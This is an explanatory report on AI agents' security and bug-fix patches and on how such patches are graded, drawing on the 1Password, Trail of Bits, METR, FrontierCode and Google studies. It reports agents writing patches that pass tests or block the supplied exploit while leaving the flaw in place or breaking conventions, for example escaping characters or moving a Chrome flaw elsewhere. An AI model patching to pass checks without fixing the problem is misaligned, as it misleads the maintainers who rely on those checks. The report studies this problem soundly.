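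Both models then graded the remaining 6,080 patches, and the researchers averaged their grades. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the main results, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the failures.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and preserved behaviour | 26.0% |
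| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit it | 49.3% |
| Fixed it but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Left it exploitable and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

The last three rows add up, after rounding, to the 53.9% of patches that 1Password reports as failed or newly vulnerable. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

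More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability without adding another were still fragile. They blocked the route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. Spring AI, for example, could evaluate an attacker's input as code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input before it reached the evaluator. A proper fix would have replaced the evaluator with a restricted one. Escaping characters may stop the known exploit, but another input might still get through.

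### The reply from Trail of Bits

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits called the 26% figure misleading. It pointed out that two of the nine prompts told the agent to apply a wrong fix, and that in one of the three modes, which accounted for 36% of the data, the agent could not build or run code. When it reanalysed the published test results without those prompts and that mode, 2,634 of the remaining 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

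The 86% does not replace the 26%, because the two figures answer different questions.

| | 1Password's 26.0% | Trail of Bits' 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Patches counted | 6,080, including those written with wrong advice or without testing | 3,067, excluding both |
| Standard | Closes every known route to the flaw and preserves behaviour | Blocks the supplied exploit |
| Evidence | Grades from two language models | Recorded test results |

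A patch that escapes a few characters in Spring AI's input could count as a success by Trail of Bits' standard and a failure by 1Password's. Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the exploit does not prove that a repair is complete, and it gives no rate of complete repairs for the 3,067 patches. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for developers, Wheeler calls the 86% far too generous as a measure of full repair.

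The wrong advice probably explains only a small part of the gap. 1Password reports a 15% success rate when the guidance was incorrect. If that rate applies to the two prompts in question, which supplied 22% of the data, the other prompts averaged about 29%, compared with 26% overall. Removing the bad prompts would therefore raise the overall rate by only about three percentage points. The effect of forbidding tests is harder to estimate from the published summaries.

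The stopping rule probably matters too. Trail of Bits found that agents with access to the exploit were told to stop once their patch defeated it, but the graders also looked for routes that the exploit did not use. The study is therefore a poor test of what agents can do when told to fix the whole flaw. It is a better test of a loop that stops at the first patch to block an exploit, as some repair systems do.

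### What remains in dispute

The graders' accuracy is a more serious problem for the 26% figure. When a model graded its own patches, it agreed with human reviewers on the exact outcome in only 65.9% of the cases they checked. The two agreed 87.7% of the time on whether the patch had fixed the original bug, and 70.5% of the time on whether it had introduced a new one.

For ActiveMQ, 8% of the verdicts wrongly treated an intended change in behaviour as a mistake, which made the results look worse. For Chrome, the graders inflated the results by accepting many patches that had moved the flaw into other code instead of removing it.

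The official Linux fix contained an error that let the program access memory one step past the allowed range, and 248 AI patches repeated it. The graders had used the official fix as their reference, so their oracle contained the same error, and they caught only 24 of these patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a polemical blog post, notes that the reported 4.5% rate of new vulnerabilities leaves out the other 224. Including them would raise the rate to about 8%.

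The sources also disagree about the success rate with correct guidance. 1Password's revised account gives 31%, while flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% from the original paper. Both give about 15% for wrong guidance, so the higher figures may come from different sets of prompts. In either case, the success rate with wrong guidance was at most half the rate with correct guidance.

Six bugs are too few to establish a general success rate. The rate ranged from 3% to 60% across them, and Trail of Bits calculates a standard error of about nine percentage points for the average. The researchers chose bugs with complex fixes, so the result provides little evidence about bugs with simple ones.

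The study had no human comparison group either. Trail of Bits reviewed the first fixes that its clients' developers wrote for 2,265 vulnerabilities and found that 283 (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem. Those developers knew their own software and had detailed reports from security engineers. The figure shows that incomplete security fixes are common among human developers too, although it is not directly comparable with the agents' results.

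In freenginx, a web server, a bug let the server use a piece of Perl code after Perl had destroyed it. An agent working with a Trail of Bits engineer wrote a patch that kept the code alive longer, but it missed one of the three vulnerable routes. The server maintainer's patch covered all three. Both patches introduced the same new crash. If a request timed out, the server discarded the request before releasing the Perl code, which could then try to use the discarded request. An exploit for the original bug would not reveal this crash, because it happens during cleanup.

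Both sides have a stake in the dispute. 1Password used the study to launch its research team. Trail of Bits runs a patching programme with OpenAI, and the 1Password paper criticizes its freenginx patch. 1Password has since said that its constraints may have limited what the agents could produce, and that the next question is whether stronger verification would change the results.

### Checking more than the supplied exploit

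*PatchBench* (2026) provides a broader estimate under stricter checks. It covers C and C++ vulnerabilities that developers fixed outside the crash stack, the chain of functions running when the program fails. An agent that only adds a guard where the crash occurs is therefore less likely to succeed. The benchmark also moves the vulnerabilities into different projects and alters the surrounding code to make it harder for agents to recall an old fix.

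Checking only the supplied exploit inflated the solve rate by an average factor of 1.83 across 11 agents, so roughly 45% of the apparent successes failed the stricter checks. That failure rate is higher than the 33% for Opus 4.7 in Le and colleagues' study, but *PatchBench* deliberately selects bugs for which a guard at the point of the crash is the wrong kind of fix. According to Wheeler, the best agent solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

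Other benchmarks have adopted similar checks. AutoPatchBench (Meta, 2025), which covers bugs found by fuzzing, fuzzes the patched program again and compares its behaviour with that of the developers' fix. *CWE-bench* (2026) requires the agent to find the vulnerability first, then write a patch that blocks the exploit and preserves behaviour.

In the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams built systems that found and repaired vulnerabilities without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs. To judge patches at scale without a person reading each one, they required a patch to stop the crash and keep the program's functionality tests passing. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* reports that Justin Cappos, who helped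 design the competition's format, thought the tools had done better than expected but were still at an early stage.

The 43 patches passed a stronger check than a single exploit, but they could still have left another way to exploit the same flaw or changed behaviour that the tests did not cover. The *PatchBench* evaluation includes the competition's top three agents, but the average factor of 1.83 does not show how much those three agents' scores fell.

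CodeMender, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, uses a debugger and other analysis tools to look for a flaw's root cause, then checks its patch with tests, fuzzing and comparisons of the program's behaviour before and after the change. A separate language model reviews the differences and sends problems back for correction. In one example, a program crashed by writing past the end of a buffer because of a mistake elsewhere in how it tracked nested XML elements. A length check at the point of the crash would have left that mistake in place.

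Google DeepMind said that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, and that human researchers had reviewed every patch before submission. This shows that the system can produce useful fixes, but its success rate is unclear because Google DeepMind did not say in the announcement how many attempts had failed.

Teams without such a system can still ask for better evidence. Trail of Bits published instructions for agents with its reply, which require a reproduction test for the original flaw. The agent must then try at least one other route to the same flaw, such as a different caller or a cleanup step, and check that normal behaviour has not changed. It must treat a failed build as inconclusive, not as proof that it has reproduced the bug. Trail of Bits has not yet reported whether agents that follow these instructions write better patches.

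## Human review and repair systems in use

An agent rarely decides whether its patch goes into the program, even if it follows such instructions. In most projects, a maintainer or code owner reads the patch and either approves it or sends it back. The reviewer is therefore the last oracle and, like any other oracle, can accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. Most teams already have reviewers, so review is an obvious way to supplement weak tests. Whether it supports the fifth premise depends on how accurate reviewers are and how much time they spend on each patch.

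### Correct patches and acceptable patches

Maintainers want a patch to behave correctly, be readable, leave unrelated code alone and fit the project's design. A function that calculates the length of February with 63 separate exceptions for century years would be correct through the year 9999, but few maintainers would merge it (add it to the project's main version).

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a C++ task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it for every warning in the program. For warnings several lines long, the model called the function for the first line and wrote the other lines directly to the stream. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The maintainer counts this as a reason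 to reject the patch, but no test of the program's current output can catch it, because that output is correct.

### METR's merge study

In March 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published the study of merge decisions mentioned earlier. METR asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to merge them. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The pull requests were for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

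The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them which patches people had written. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although they rated the average one as 90% of the way to being mergeable. A maintainer's decision therefore depends partly on taste and on standards that may have changed since the original merge.

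METR allowed for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the score from SWE-bench's automated grader. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these two gaps imply the following averages:

| | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the automated grader | 58% |
| Maintainers would merge, adjusted | 33% |
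| Maintainers would merge, unadjusted | 23% |

METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch by mistake. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the true share of mergeable patches is lower than 33%.

For each patch they rejected, the maintainers chose a main reason: it did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or it worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.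 GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Claude models.

The agents had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. But METR also helped the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests and by removing stray debugging files from the patches.

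The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap could reflect that person's standards as much as the quality of the patches.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found far more tests that reject valid patches, but OpenAI had selected tasks that its model often failed. METR's 31 patches were not a random sample either, so the rate of false rejections across the benchmark is uncertain.

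The study gives only weak evidence that the gap between automated scores and merge rates is growing. Automated scores improved 9.6 percentage points per year faster than merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. All five models are also more than a year old.

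### A benchmark that imitates a maintainer

A maintainer can't review every patch from every new model, so the coding company Cognition had maintainers write down their standards in advance. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks for its FrontierCode benchmark from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grader applies several kinds of check:

| What it checks | How |
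|---|---|
| Behaviour | It runs tests, in some cases after a language model has adapted them to the names used in the patch |
| Existing features and style | It runs the project's build, regression tests and style checks |
| The agent's own tests | It runs them on the original code, where they have to fail |
| Scope | It limits which files, and how many lines, the patch may change |
| Code quality | A language model reads the patch and applies a criterion written by the maintainer |

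Two of these checks address problems from earlier sections. Adapting the tests to the patch would help with the pylint task from OpenAI's audit. Running the agent's tests on the original code exposes the uninformative checks that Xu and Wu found to be common.

The maintainer marks some criteria as blocking, meaning a patch must meet them to be merged. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other patch's score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets, so a model's average score can't be higher than the share of its patches that meet every blocking criterion.

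Before Cognition accepts a task, its author must try to pass the grader with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then write a valid solution that differs from the reference and check that it passes. Lu and colleagues say this process produced a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Elsewhere they give the same figure for all misclassifications, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong patches.

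Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the second version in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. If an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. An agent working only from the issue and a reproduction test would have little reason to look for the second bug.

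The stricter version 2.0 separates the models more clearly. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The best score since then is 49.1%, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports for Claude Fable 5.2. At least that share of its patches must therefore have met every blocking criterion.

These scores can't be compared directly with METR's merge rates, because FrontierCode's tasks are harder and no maintainer reads the submitted patches. The benchmark measures how well a patch meets standards that a maintainer thought of beforehand, and a language model judges whether it meets some of them. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in which skills the benchmark rewards.

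### Repair systems inside large companies

Companies have let automated repair tools propose patches to their developers for years. An early example was SapFix, which Facebook described in 2019. It built patches for crashes from templates, small mutations and reversals of recent changes, an approach similar to those of GenProg and PAR. It then tested the patches, but an engineer had to approve any that passed before they went into the program.

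Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, describe a newer system at Google. The proposer is a version of Passerine, the agent whose results appeared in the section on candidate patches. In a live deployment, the system worked on null pointer exceptions, crashes that occur when a program tries to use an object that isn't there. It processed each bug as follows:

1. The agent makes up to five separate attempts, each with at most 25 steps.
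2. The system builds the patched code and runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files. It discards any patch that fails.
3. It discards an attempt if the last test command the agent ran had failed.
4. A language model reads the bug report and the original code, and writes a short specification of what a correct fix should do.
5. A second call to a language model compares the patch with this specification and accepts or rejects it, giving a reason and a confidence score.
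6. If several patches survive, the system picks one by majority vote, treating patches that differ only in names as the same.
7. The owner of the code reviews that patch, and the system submits it if the owner accepts.

The owner sees at most one patch per bug. The system runs only the tests that depend directly on the changed files because, in Google's single shared repository, the number of indirectly affected tests can grow very quickly. A patch that breaks code that depends indirectly on those files could therefore reach the owner after passing every test the system ran.

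Cambronero and colleagues also cite a system at Meta that Maddila and colleagues described in 2025. Its agent starts from failing tests and gets feedback from test runs and static analysis, which examines code without running it. The system also has a patch critic, so both companies filter patches before a person reviews them.

### Withholding doubtful patches

Google's researchers tested two ways of showing developers fewer bad patches, bug abstention and patch validation. In bug abstention, a language model reads the bug report before the agent starts and estimates the chance that the agent will succeed. If the estimate is below 0.5, the system skips the bug. Patch validation uses the checks in steps 2 to 5 above, and can accept either every patch that the model approves or only those with the highest confidence scores.

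They evaluated both on 174 bugs reported by people, with 20 attempts per bug, and counted an attempt as a success if it passed a held-out reproduction test. The first three columns of the table are their results. The last two are derived from those results, assuming that a developer reads one patch for each remaining bug.

| Policy | Bugs left | Chance that a patch succeeds | Patches read per success | Expected successes |
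|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 174 | 11% | 8.9 | 20 |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% | 4.8 | 8 |
| Abstention, then any approved patch | 33 | 29% | 3.4 | 10 |
| Abstention, then top quarter by confidence | 25 | 35% | 2.9 | 9 |
| Abstention, then top tenth by confidence | 12 | 53% | 1.9 | 6 |

The strictest policy raises the chance that a patch succeeds from about one in nine to one in two, but loses about two thirds of the successes. Most of the loss comes from abstention. The reported percentages imply that the agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts, and that abstention kept only 17 of those 47. On these figures, using the top quarter looks like a better compromise than the strictest policy, since it gives more expected successes and still leaves only 25 patches to read.

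Patch validation relied heavily on the confidence score. When the model answered only yes or no, it approved 76% of the successful patches and 42% of the failed ones, so its approval multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.8. A version that read the agent's full record of its work, without the specification, approved nearly all the successful patches but also 93% of the failed ones. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch biases a model toward approval, which would explain why a separate check of the bug report alone still helps.

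A generated specification can repeat the agent's mistake. According to one report, numbers should appear without a decimal point in a particular case, but the agent removed the decimal point everywhere. The specification named the right function to change but did not limit the change to that case, so the validator approved the patch. The specification and the patch omitted the same condition, which is the problem with correlated checks described earlier.

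Validation also helped in the live deployment. On 198 null pointer bugs, 38% of the patches that passed the build and tests were acceptable. Keeping only the 10% with the highest confidence scores raised this to 62%. Code owners judged some of the patches, and the researchers judged those that no owner had reviewed.

The benefit was smaller for 50 bugs that came with a reproduction test, such as memory errors and data races (faults that depend on the timing of parallel tasks). Half of the patches that passed the reproduction test were acceptable, and strict validation raised this to 62%. A developer who instead looked at four patches that had passed the test had a 74% chance of seeing at least one acceptable patch. For data races, validation did slightly worse than the reproduction test alone. The researchers suspect that some patches stopped the race by locking too much of the program, which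 makes other tasks wait. Such a patch would be technically correct, but a Google developer might not accept it.

These experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a current system would probably succeed more often at every stage. The tradeoff would remain as long as the filter sometimes rejects good patches.

### What a review costs

An agent can produce another patch in minutes for very little money, but someone still has to read it. If reading a patch takes r minutes and writing the fix by hand would take w minutes, reading it saves time on average only when

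chance that the patch is acceptable > r / w

If reviewing a patch takes 10 minutes and writing the fix takes an hour, review saves time on average only when the patch's chance of success is above 17%. Google's unfiltered patches, at 11%, would waste developers' time, while all four filtered policies would save it. Showing fewer patches can save more time. Compared with the top-quarter policy, showing a patch for every bug adds 149 patches to read and about 11 successes, a success rate of about 7%, which is well below the threshold.

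The formula leaves out several factors. A developer may learn something from a patch they reject, but a wrong patch that looks right takes longer to reject than an obviously bad one, and large patches take longer to read. A patch can pass Google's reproduction test and still be unacceptable, so developers would have to read more patches per merge than the table suggests. The best threshold is much higher for a bug with a trivial fix, because a developer could write the fix in about the time it takes to check one.

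METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. It suggests that this result is a little less surprising given that patches can pass tests without being mergeable. However, the early 2025 study covers much older tools, and reviewing is only one thing that can slow a developer down. METR also proposes timing people and agents through the whole cycle of writing, review and revision, which would measure more directly how much time review takes.

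Good bug reports also reduce reviewers' work. The reports that passed Google's abstention step were about 60% longer than the ones it rejected, and contained an average of 5.3 words that looked like names from the code, compared with 3.0. This doesn't prove that adding detail makes a bug easier to fix, since some bugs are easier to describe because they are simple. But naming the function that behaves incorrectly takes a reporter little effort, and it also helps a reviewer judge the patch.

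### Whether reviewers catch wrong patches

The calculation above assumes that the developer recognizes an acceptable patch on reading it. However, the 35 professional developers mentioned earlier often disagreed about which patches were correct. All five judgments of a patch matched for only 118 of the 189 patches (62%). This level of agreement would be expected if each developer independently departed from the usual verdict 9% of the time, because 0.91^5 is about 0.62.

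If reviewers' errors were independent, a majority of five would be wrong on fewer than 1% of patches. Wu and colleagues report that the majority matched the original studies' labels for most groups of patches. But reviewers' errors are probably correlated, as those of other checks often are. Generated tests found errors in several patches that earlier researchers had accepted as correct. The 35 developers did not maintain the projects, so they may have missed things that a maintainer would have known. However, many projects merge a patch after only one review.

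METR's study didn't include patches already known to be wrong, so it can't show how often maintainers accept wrong patches. Its main evidence about the maintainers' accuracy is that they rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Many of those rejections may have been about style, so maintainers could still judge correctness fairly accurately even if their verdicts on acceptability are noisy.

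Merged code also contains faults that its reviewers missed. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the version the project originally merged. Cognition says that its later automated and human checks often found subtle edge cases in the merged versions, and that one of its auditing agents found a security vulnerability, which the company reported to the maintainers. The official Linux fix in the 1Password study also had a memory error. A team that uses review to make up for weak tests should therefore expect some faults to get past both, especially when reviewers read a patch less carefully because the tests pass.
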